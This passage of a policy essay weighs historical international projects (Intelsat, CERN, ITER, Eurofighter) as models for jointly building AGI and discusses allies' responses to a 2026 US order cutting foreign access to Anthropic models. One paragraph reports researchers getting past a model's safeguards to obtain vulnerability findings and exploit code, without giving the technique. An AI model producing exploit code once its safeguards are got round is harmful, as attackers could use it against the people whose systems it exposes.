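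Contracts were a disappointment for most members. The agreement required COMSAT to look for the best equipment at the best price, and to spread the work in proportion to the quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. American firms had years of experience and research from NASA, so they rarely faced a comparable bid. By 1972 the United States was providing 52% of Intelsat's capital and receiving 92% of its spending. The other members provided 48% and received at most 8%, so American industry got more than ten times as much work per dollar invested.

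This is the opposite of fair return. It avoided the duplicate factories that raise the cost of joint weapons, but it meant that foreign governments paid for American firms to gain experience. Pressure from members did have some effect. When COMSAT ordered a fourth generation of satellites from the American firm Hughes in 1968, the contract included extensive foreign subcontracting.

Intelsat's treaty let members use inventions and technical data produced under its contracts without royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites and not for rockets. Forethought lists free use among the main benefits, but its summary suggests a broader right than the treaty gave. A European firm could learn how to supply Intelsat, but it had no free licence to build a competing system. An AGI project could similarly let members study or run a model but not train a successor from it.

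Intelsat did little to bring in skilled people. Members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, but COMSAT had to approve them. COMSAT ran the system and did much of the research in its own laboratories in Maryland. A country that wanted its engineers to learn by designing satellites had to pay for that elsewhere.

Access to rockets came with similar limits. NASA launched Intelsat's satellites, and members did not have to share the cost of developing the rockets. But in September 1965 President Johnson approved a policy against helping other countries build communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat. This left European governments less free to build their own systems, which was one reason they later paid for the Ariane rocket.

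### What changed in 1973

The Europeans had accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The interim agreements required a new conference, and both sides expected Europe's technology to improve in the meantime. The United States wanted control early because the choice of satellite would determine which countries the system could serve.

Negotiations on the permanent agreements began in February 1969, and the agreements took effect four years later. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. New members had already reduced the American share to about 52% since 1964, but the cap ended the American majority, so the United States could no longer settle ordinary questions alone. Management passed gradually from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and the agreements made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems.

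Intelsat, then, mostly worked for its members. Telephone companies got a cheaper service, investors earned a return, and Europe gained influence once it had some technology of its own. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started only in the early 1970s and remained small. Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted more than a decade, until it lost customers to regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

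### Sharing a laboratory

CERN gives its members a different benefit, the use of machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Twelve European governments founded the laboratory in 1954, and it now has 25 member states. Each pays according to its national income, so Germany contributes about a fifth of the total. Together the members pay somewhat more than 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. The European AI institution described earlier would cost about eight times as much each year, so CERN's record doesn't show that governments would keep paying that much.

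A small member saves a lot of money, because it pays a few per cent of the cost, or less, and its physicists can work on the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle accelerator. They can keep their jobs at universities at home, so a small country need not lose them to the host. This is one way to avoid a new brain drain inside a partnership, but it depends on open research, because people who work on a secret model cannot take it back to their universities.

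CERN's rule for awarding contracts falls between Intelsat's rule and strict fair return. CERN normally buys from the lowest qualified bidder. But if that firm comes from a country that already receives plenty of work, a firm from a country that receives too little may win the contract by matching the lowest price, provided its own bid was close enough. This could work for an AI project's buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. It would help less with advanced chips, because there may not be a second supplier able to match the offer.

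Countries can get much of CERN's scientific benefit without becoming full members. The United States contributed $531 million to building the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors, and many American physicists use them. CERN publishes its results, so even countries that pay nothing can learn from them. Its members accept this because knowledge of particle physics is no less useful to them when others have it. A model that gave its owners a commercial or military lead would be less useful to them if others had it too.

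### Dividing an aircraft

The Eurofighter is an example of governments paying to keep industrial skills. On the earlier estimates, Britain would save about a third of the development cost, although the total nearly doubled. Under fair return, Italy made the left wing and Spain made the right, and each of the four countries assembled its own aircraft.

The partners got modern aircraft and kept engineers who knew how to build them, but the aircraft arrived late. Britain received its first about four and a half years after the original target. The National Audit Office found in 2011 that Britain was paying 75% more for each aircraft than it had first expected, partly because it had cut its order, which spread the fixed costs over fewer aircraft. That increase doesn't measure the cost of sharing, because a national programme would also have had fixed costs.

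In 1985 France left the talks that led to the Eurofighter, mainly because it wanted to lead the design and needed a lighter aircraft that could fly from carriers. It built the Rafale alone, which allows a rough comparison with the shared project. France paid the whole development bill but kept control over the design, the work and export sales. It could afford to do so, and the saving from sharing costs was not enough to make it give up that control.

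States have fewer reasons to divide the work this way for AI, because each country can use the finished model even if it was trained elsewhere. But if ministers insist on data centres at home, the Eurofighter project suggests that they would consider some of the extra cost worth paying.

### Building a reactor from parts

ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, went further in dividing the work. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed its agreement in 2006. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost, and each other member pays about 9%. Every member receives the technical knowledge from the whole project.

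The seven members of ITER, an international fusion project, contribute mostly finished components instead of cash. Their own firms make the parts, so public money stays at home and local engineers learn to build fusion equipment. Several members make the same kind of component so that each gets these benefits. Six of the seven produced superconducting cable for one set of magnets, and South Korea and Europe divided the sections of the reactor's steel vessel between them.

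The central organisation has to fit these parts together without full control over the firms that make them. If one member is late, the others may have to wait. Engineers found that some vessel sections did not fit together precisely enough to weld, and that cooling pipes on other components had cracked. Both needed long repairs. Members also pay for their components in their own currencies and at their own prices, so nobody has a reliable figure for the project's total cost.

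ITER's organisers once hoped to start the reactor in 2016. In 2024 they proposed starting research operations in 2034 and estimated that the new plan would cost another €5 billion. These problems came partly from sharing the project, because contributions in kind made it harder to change the design and assign responsibility for mistakes. ITER is also the first machine of its kind, and the pandemic disrupted the work.

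Members that wanted know-how accepted this duplication partly so that each would learn more. The arrangement has worked badly for those that wanted a working reactor soon. The AI partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would also accept contributions in kind, but compute is easier to combine than pieces of a steel vessel if the members use similar chips and fast connections. It would still be sensible for one central team to choose the equipment and for the partnership to accept cash from members that have nothing it needs.

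### Foreign money that never came

The Superconducting Super Collider was an American attempt to build a much larger accelerator than CERN's. President Reagan approved it in 1987, and the government chose a site in Texas the following year. Its supporters presented it as a way to restore American leadership in physics and expected other countries to help pay.

By 1991 the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $8 billion, and the plan relied on about $1.7 billion from abroad. Japan was the most important potential contributor, but it never committed the money. Other offers were small. By 1993 the estimate had passed $11 billion, and Congress cancelled the project after spending about $2 billion and digging more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

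The missing foreign money was one of several causes, along with rising costs, pressure in Congress to reduce the deficit, and the end of the Cold War. But the failure shows a weakness in asking for partners late. The United States had already chosen the site and the design, so other governments would have gained little influence or work by contributing money. Europe was also planning the Large Hadron Collider, which gave its governments a better alternative.

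Intelsat succeeded even though COMSAT had also ordered a satellite before it had partners. COMSAT could pay for the system alone and Europe had no comparable system, whereas the Super Collider needed foreign money and Europe had an alternative. An American AGI project that chose its companies and sites before inviting allies would be in COMSAT's stronger position only if it could finish without them.

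### The benefits compared

| Project | Savings | Skilled people | Supplies or access | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Large for most members, unnecessary for the United States | Few gains outside the United States | Good service, with limits on using the technology elsewhere | Overwhelmingly American |
| CERN | Large | Strong, with scientists able to keep posts at home | Shared machines and published results | Some help for members with too little work |
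| Eurofighter | About a third of expected development cost for Britain | Partners kept their design and production skills | Aircraft for every partner, but late | Shares for every partner |
| ITER | Possible, but the total cost is unclear | Wide spread of engineering knowledge | No working reactor yet | Each member's firms make its components |
| Super Collider | None | The team broke up | None | Work ended in 1993 |

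No project in the table did well on everything. Intelsat bought from the strongest suppliers, so it did little for industry in most member countries. The Eurofighter and ITER spread the work among their members, which raised costs or made delays harder to avoid. A government that joins an AGI project should decide whether it mainly wants the finished system or the experience of building it, because the rules that best serve one goal often hurt the other.

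### How far AI differs

Private companies have much more power in AI than they had in satellites. In the 1960s the American government controlled the rockets, so AT&T could not launch a satellite without its help. Congress could give the job to a new company, COMSAT, and partly make up for this by letting AT&T buy shares. At the end of 1972 AT&T held 2.9 million of them, or 29%. Today companies own nearly all the advanced AI chips and already sell the leading models. Four American technology companies planned to spend more than 3,000 times COMSAT's $200 million on capital projects in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. A government would have to hire, buy or restrain such companies before it had much to share with its allies.

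AI also changes faster than states negotiate. Intelsat's interim agreements came two years after the law that created COMSAT, and its members spent four years on the permanent agreements. If the cost of the leading training run multiplies by 2.4 each year, as Abecassis and colleagues assume, it would rise almost 6-fold in two years and 33-fold in four. An AGI treaty that set a fixed budget would be out of date before it took effect. Intelsat's short first agreement, with a promise to renegotiate, is therefore easier to copy than ITER's detailed division of parts.

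AGI's military value could make these benefits harder to share. Intelsat could serve many countries with a civilian system because armed forces built separate satellites for their most sensitive messages. Even so, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. The same AGI model could write commercial software and plan a cyberattack. Forethought suggests giving full technical access to a small group of founders and less to everyone else. That could protect the model, but the other members would miss out on much of what countries gained from CERN and ITER, where scientists could publish their results and engineers could take home what they learned.

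## What would the United States gain that it does not already have?

American companies already build the leading models, and private investors pay for them. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to the blueprint. That share has probably not fallen much, because four American companies alone planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, although some of that money goes on data centres abroad.

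The benefits of a shared project to the United States depend on whether the country would otherwise run a government project or leave development to regulated companies. The present arrangement is much closer to private development, and several of the benefits MacAskill lists in his note for Forethought would matter only to a government that had already decided to build AGI itself.

### Money, researchers and chips

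The federal government pays for very little frontier development. Its Genesis Mission links Energy Department laboratories with companies to speed up scientific research. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic pledged another $2.4 billion in October, according to *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (Mother Jones, 2026). The four companies' capital spending plans are almost 100 times the two sums combined. If the United States joined MacAskill's project, it would pay about 58% of the costs that investors now cover voluntarily.

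Belfield partly answers this question. He would keep companies and large investors in the project, because they expect a return and are already willing to spend. Governments would probably borrow their share. Several governments making similar bets might together pay less interest than one government making a huge bet, because lenders would be spreading their risk.

American companies can also hire foreign researchers without a treaty. Fewer now come, but Washington could change its visa rules. Allies would be more useful if the government put development behind strict security. Belfield writes that staff at government sites may need to be citizens or even born in the country, ask permission to attend foreign conferences, and work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. He expects such rules to hurt recruitment badly and slow research. Allied governments could then supply people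 they had already vetted, but these people would mostly replace researchers the security rules had kept out.

The United States already has some control over foreign chip suppliers. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can require an American export licence if the factory used American software or machines to make it, as nearly every advanced factory does. The United States used this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. American licensing can also cover foreign machines that contain enough controlled American parts, and the law bars American citizens from helping certain Chinese chip factories.

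Washington can use these powers to make it very costly for ASML to supply China, but it cannot order ASML to build more machines or TSMC to serve an American project before its other customers. The main gain from membership would therefore be promises of priority and new capacity. American companies already buy some of this with long-term contracts, and a government could offer purchase guarantees without giving the supplier's country a vote. Shared decisions might still make export controls easier to enforce, since the Dutch government has resisted controls that Washington tried to impose by itself.

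### Legitimacy and a longer lead

Belfield calls a project legitimate if people widely accept it as fair and it distributes the benefits of AI broadly. Allies who accept a project are more likely to keep their markets open to it. The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 damaged American standing. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 countries were "quite annoyed and upset". At the G7 summit that week, Canada's Cohere was offering governments ownership of their models and data and computing power at home, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). But Washington could repair much of the damage by guaranteeing allies access to American models, which would be a smaller concession than giving them 48% of the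 equity in AGI.

A shared project might also reassure China. Belfield argues that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president could not easily persuade allies and companies to join such an attack in secret. Partners would also have to tell each other when a training run would start and how much compute it would use. They could share some of that information with China without revealing how the model works.

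MacAskill puts more weight on the extra time that a longer lead would provide. A developer well ahead of its competitors could pause for a few months and would be under less pressure to build risky military applications. But allies would add little to the lead directly, because they have so little compute. Combining the efforts of competing American companies could add far more, and Washington could do that without any foreign partner. The United States needs allies mainly to keep chips and chipmaking machines from its rivals.

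A country with a longer lead might not use it to slow down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, model two equal rivals, such as the United States and China, that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost c on both, to represent accidents, misuse and conflict. Against a careful rival, accelerating pays if

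(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the advantage of being first. With the invented values A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10, the left side is 16, so each country accelerates whatever the other does. Each then has an expected value of 50, compared with 60 if both had been careful. If c rises to 20, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a careful rival, and both can stay careful as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

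Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. In the example where c was 10, accelerating was worth a net 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and countries stick to their first choice, careful development has to earn only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating to outweigh that 6. Restraint is therefore easier when AGI seems far away.

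The RAND model does not include allies, but it can be extended to include a leader. Suppose partners raised the American chance of being first to 90% if both countries were careful, and to 95% if only the United States accelerated. With c at 10, accelerating would gain 0.05 × 80, or 4, so the United States would have no reason to accelerate against a careful China.

Abraham and colleagues make the debatable assumption that both countries bear the full cost c once either accelerates, even if the careful one reaches AGI first. On that assumption, the United States would gain nothing by holding back if China raced anyway. MacAskill's argument requires that a careful leader can reach AGI first and avoid much of the danger. If that is right, a lead is worth far more than the RAND model implies.

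### Checks on whoever controls AGI

MacAskill also counts outside checks on power as a benefit to the United States. If the founders split the encrypted model, two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. Members would also set limits on the AI's design, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person. He thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears domination by the others and would demand safeguards.

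Belfield cites the Manhattan Project as an example of how few people can control a national programme. The American government paid for part of the atomic bomb through an account it kept secret from the Cabinet, the vice-president and Congress. A project that needed money from several parliaments would be much harder to hide.

These checks would protect other countries from the United States and Americans from their own government. But a president negotiating the treaty would probably see them as limits on what he could do. A president who expected the other party to win the next election might value them more, as might members of Congress who feared losing their own powers.

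### What the United States would give up

MacAskill says his plan would let the United States entrench its dominance through a monopoly it largely controls. The country would still lose some of the control it has now.

Half of the project's compute would be in other founding countries, even though electricity is generally cheaper in the United States. The founding countries' leaders would also have switches to shut down the data centres, meant to stop the US government from seizing the centres once AGI exists. MacAskill does not specify how many leaders would have to agree to a shutdown, and if one were enough, New Zealand alone could halt the project.

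The project would own the models and the intellectual property, and 48% of the equity would belong to others. American companies that did not win the development contract would also need the project's approval for their largest training runs. This could be the biggest concession, because no other founder has as many leading AI companies to restrict.

With 52% of the equity, the United States could block any major decision. Whether other countries could also block one depends on which of two rules in MacAskill's note applies. His summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty mentions only the votes. Under the treaty's rule, if only the founders voted, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78%, and could make major decisions alone. Other countries would have to buy more than 11% of the equity before the United States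 needed anyone else's vote. Under the summary's rule, the United States would also need six of the nine founders to agree, from the first day.

### An American-run alternative

Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies in which Washington would give up much less:

| | MacAskill's plan | Belfield's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | In the United States |
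| Major decisions | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders | Washington decides after notifying or consulting allies |
| Security | Founders each hold part of the encrypted model | American security agencies protect the data centres |
| What an unhappy ally can do | Vote against a decision or refuse to help decrypt the model | Object, and leave if that fails |

The partnership would start with a pilot. Governments would commit to buying the next generation of chips, since companies would already have ordered the current one, then build a cluster and train a frontier model. If this worked, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Allies could use the models through a central service, or license organisations at home to hold copies under supervision. Private developers might join later, because chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership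 first.

Belfield ranks a shared project against private and purely national ones on seven criteria. He puts it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and feasibility should count for more than the other criteria, because a project that never starts provides none of the other benefits.

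His plan's benefits may also be limited because it requires so little of the United States. Allies that can only object or leave have influence while the project needs their money and chips. Once Washington has the finished model, their departure would matter much less, so they would be a weak check when one was most needed.

Belfield would leave decisions to Washington because he thinks formal voting could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. MacAskill also worries about bureaucracy, warning that a slow project could fall behind its competitors and an incompetent one could lose control of its AI.

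Leaks are the other main worry. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, was perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy in the Manhattan Project, though several Americans spied for it too. As an example with invented numbers, if nine governments know the same secrets and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 17%. Splitting the encrypted model would protect it from a leak by one partner, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from revealing how the project trained it. Belfield replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that strict rules could reduce the risk.

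### Two expectations about AI

How American leaders judged this bargain would depend on whether they expected AI to matter about as much as electricity or took seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion. MacAskill describes an explosion in which algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, and growth might accelerate until output doubled every year.

Cost-sharing matters more in the electricity scenario, because leaders would compare AGI with other large investments. But investors are already paying for that kind of technology, so a government would have little reason to run a project at all.

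If leaders expected an explosion, the gains would look so large that partners' money would matter less. Control would probably matter more, though MacAskill does not say so. A president who thought AGI could decide the balance of world power would be reluctant to need five other governments' permission to deploy it. Threats from other countries might still persuade the president to share. MacAskill expects more extreme threats in this scenario, such as withholding chipmaking equipment, because countries that were left out would risk losing all power.

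MacAskill considers a shared project more likely if leaders expect an explosion, but thinks they are more likely to expect something like electricity. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they expect an explosion, and that their chance of joining is 20% if they do and 2% if they don't. The overall chance of joining would be 7.4%, with about four-fifths of it coming from the less likely scenario. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why he suggests making political leaders more aware of a possible explosion.

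### What Washington did in 2026

At a G7 lunch in France in June, the heads of two leading American laboratories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led coalition on international rules and standards, which would be more limited than a shared project. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes this account to unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. Amodei reportedly wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excluded China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

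Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set testing standards. He told leaders at the summit that "No single lab should be making the decisions", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). His colleague Chris Lehane said agreeing on standards could help countries keep access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The lunch produced no binding commitments. A coalition like this could give Washington some of the legitimacy of a shared project while American companies kept their models.

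President Trump's language has since been closer to MacAskill's explosion scenario. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, and wrote that many people consider the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet. He said the goal was to keep the United States in first place, according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026). Jay Clayton, one of the officials leading the group, argued that being ahead helps the country deal with risks from its adversaries. Clayton values a lead for some of the same reasons as MacAskill, but wants the United States to hold it alone.

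The administration accepts that it needs partners for supply chains. When ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, the State Department said that no nation could secure the foundations of the new era alone. Germany and the Netherlands were expected to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). However, the declaration covers protecting supply chains, not jointly developing models.

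Washington is also talking to China about safety. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Just before the summit, VOA reported that a planned emergency channel for AI incidents was not yet working. Abraham and colleagues expect that, unless each government can check what the other is doing, mistrust will persist even if both would prefer to slow down.

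At a press briefing on 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This is not yet a rule, but if the US government applied the same policy to a shared project, it could not accept MacAskill's plan to put half the compute in other countries, while Belfield's plan would keep all the compute in the United States.

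## Why would other states join, and which project?

Most governments that might join a shared project have no frontier model of their own. They can rely on foreign models or try to do without them. Abecassis and colleagues argue that both choices are bad, because the first leads to dependency and the second to weakness.

### Dependency or weakness

A state that relies on foreign models gives the supplier's country several ways to exploit it. The supplier could copy sensitive data, restrict the service, keep the best capabilities for itself or demand worse terms of trade. The supplier's training choices would also shape what every application built on the model tells people. Governments are especially exposed because, while a company can change suppliers, citizens can't opt out of a tax office or a public hospital that runs on a foreign model.

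A state that limits its use of foreign models avoids these risks but may fall behind. Countries with frontier AI could become more productive, make scientific discoveries sooner and develop cyberweapons that defeat existing defences. If AI also speeds up AI research, their lead would grow. In the memo's worst case, AI replaces human labour in entire industries, and a country without frontier access cannot take part in them at any price.

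The severity of the dilemma depends on how much better the best foreign model is than a state's alternatives. Much of the disagreement about joining comes from different expectations of how large this gap will be.

Members of a partnership would get guaranteed, cheap access to the models, which would reduce the risk of being cut off. How much it would reduce that risk depends on how the partnership provides access. Abecassis and colleagues leave that choice to the founders, who could license models to members, run them from a central service, publish them, or combine these methods. A member with a licensed copy on its own servers could keep using it during a dispute. Access through a central service could be cut off, although members with different interests would find it harder to agree on withholding a model than a single government would.

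A state that worries about income from automated work flowing abroad might also join for a share of the profits. In MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, the founders other than the United States would hold an average of 1.9% each. That stake would earn about $19 billion a year if the project made $1 trillion in annual profit, but less than $1 billion if it made $50 billion. A government could use the money to support people who had lost their jobs.

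A say in decisions matters because access and income don't let a state influence how the AI behaves or when the project slows down. Abecassis and colleagues also expect members to have more influence in negotiations over global AI rules, because members would have a model of their own to bargain with.

### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a cyberdefence programme. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos 5, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. They worked in sectors such as energy, water, health and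 telecommunications, in countries including France, Germany, Japan, India and Australia.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

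The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It also affected people who had never opened an Anthropic product, because many companies build models into their own software. If that software sent a foreign employee's request to Fable 5, the company could have been exporting a controlled technology.

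The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order did little to keep the capability from attackers. But most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which was arguing against the order, and the company acknowledged that it had to train a new safeguard to block the technique.

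The government restored access to Americans first, letting a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when to restore Mythos 5 to its wider group of American and foreign partners.

The settlement did not rule out another cut-off. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. He added that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*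 (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

Most countries probably lost little directly, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Suppose a country gets benefits worth 100 a year from the best model and 80 from the next best. Without the best model for 19 days, it would lose 20 × 19/365, or about 1. Without it permanently, the country would lose 20 a year. A hospital or bank with no fallback would lose much more. The episode matters mainly as evidence that a longer cut-off could happen.

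Leicht thinks Washington was worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it could use quickly, without seriously considering the effect on allies. If so, he argues, being a good ally offers little protection from such controls.

### How allies responded

The EU said the order showed its need for "technological sovereignty", according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned about relying on a few powerful American companies.

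Accounts conflict over whether Britain asked for an exemption. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reported that Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying for one, and that Washington's answer was "zero chance". Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026). An American official told the New York Post that it would make no sense to exempt even G7 allies.

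European leaders raised the matter at the G7 summit in France that week. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing the best models would benefit both sides, since European and American companies already rely on each other's technology. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted close coordination with Washington but said Europe had to catch up, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). President Macron of France called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down, as Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports.

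Macron also warned that American AI companies would lose value if Washington could switch them off overnight. This is one of the allies' better arguments because it gives the United States a commercial reason for restraint, but it works only if customers can turn to other suppliers.

Several delegations discussed a "trusted partner" status that would let approved countries or companies keep using the most advanced models. The summit ended without an agreement, and Clubic points out that Washington would have defined the status and could have withdrawn it on its own. The White House has since run a trusted partner programme that gives companies access to models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the rules as unclear.

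### Joining the United States or building without it

Allies that no longer want to rely on an ordinary commercial contract could ask for a place in an American-led project or build a model with other middle powers:

| | Join an American-led project | Build without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier access | Possibly soon, because American companies already have the models | Only if the partners manage to build one |
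| Who could cut a member off | Washington, by breaking or changing the agreement | Other members, or Washington by withholding chips |
| Income | A small share of what could be the leading developer | A larger share of a business that may have few customers |
| Say in decisions | Limited by the American majority | Greater for most members |
| Likely American response | Support, if Washington proposed the project | Pressure, or better offers to individual members |

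A project without the United States would still depend on it for chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that getting enough computing power in practice means using American-designed chips, and that their plan assumes these remain available. They would let the partnership rent foreign computing power at first, but warn that renting makes members more vulnerable over time.

Even so, it is safer to depend on another country for chips than for a model. Anthropic's users lost Fable 5 in one evening. If Washington stopped chip sales, the partnership could keep running the chips it had already installed, which might last about four years. It would fall behind the frontier but would have time to negotiate or find another supplier.

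Suppose that a state would fall back on the same open-weight models if either American access or a partnership failed, and that a working frontier model is equally useful to it whoever built it. Before costs, the better choice is then the plan more likely to succeed. A government that puts the chance of lasting American access at 60% should prefer that access to a partnership with a 40% chance of reaching the frontier, unless the partnership offers enough extra control or income to make up the difference. If another shutdown lowered the chance of lasting American access to 30%, the partnership would be the better choice even without those advantages.

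Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because members would gain datasets, infrastructure and skilled people. But they concede that only models competitive with the frontier would help protect members from dependency and weakness. Governments could get many of the other benefits from an ordinary research programme.

### Three coalitions without the United States

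The blueprint leaves its membership open, but two other proposals name countries. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, suggested in February 2026 that the EU start a "club" of AI middle powers. In an essay written just after the Fable order, Leicht asks what a serious attempt to reach the frontier would require.

| Proposal | Members | How it would compete |
|---|---|---|
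| Blueprint | Middle powers, not named | Pool resources and bet on promising research |
| ECFR's club | The EU with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea | Explore alternative kinds of AI and pool computing power |
| Leicht's coalition | The EU, Canada and Australia, with others invited later | Spend enough to compete with methods that already work |

ECFR's *Capability club*, like the blueprint, argues for pooling costs instead of relying on a superpower. It points out that even Britain's relationship with Washington suffered when the United States used its technological dominance to demand concessions on trade and regulation.

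The club would fund joint research into approaches that leading companies have neglected. AI for robots is one example, because it could be useful even if it doesn't lead to a better general model. Members would also share data centres. The EU would open its planned AI gigafactories to other middle powers in return for payment and access to theirs. The club would start with development and leave regulation until later, because governments such as Japan's and India's currently care more about innovation.

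Leicht doubts that research bets will be enough. He thinks a state that believes the frontier is decisive has to compete using methods known to work, and that publicly funded blue-skies research would produce its first results after American superintelligence was already in use. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the leaders' performance while spending less. But a partnership that hopes to escape dependence on the best models has to do more than come close. The two companies are better evidence that a middle power can build a useful fallback cheaply.

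A project that comes second may also be unprofitable. Leicht points to xAI, which now rents computing power to Anthropic, and to Meta's struggling Superintelligence Lab. He concludes that governments would have to fund the project, partly because private capital markets in middle powers are too small, and treat it as a strategic asset instead of an investment.

Leicht chooses members by whether they could withstand American pressure. The United States might threaten a member's trade or security, or offer it data centres and an exemption from export controls if it left. Britain looks most likely to meet Washington's conditions for such a deal, and he doubts it would refuse. A coalition that counted on British researchers and Japanese or Korean chip firms could lose them when it needed them. So he would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, offer cooperation to countries such as Norway,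 Switzerland and New Zealand, and charge latecomers more. He thinks another shutdown or two could change minds in London, Tokyo and Seoul.

Even the smaller group might not hold together, and Leicht wants members to commit most of their resources in advance. If members paid in proportion to the size of their economies, the EU would pay more than four-fifths of the cost. The project could therefore survive financially if Canada or Australia left. Disagreement inside the EU would be much more dangerous, because the United States could make separate offers to 27 governments with different industries and security needs.

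Leicht still supports cooperation with the United States. He thinks middle powers' best chance is to make American companies depend on them too, use AI well and negotiate secure access. He proposes the coalition for governments that conclude this approach has failed, and accepts that some readers will take the plan's difficulty as proof that no one should try it.

### What governments have pooled so far

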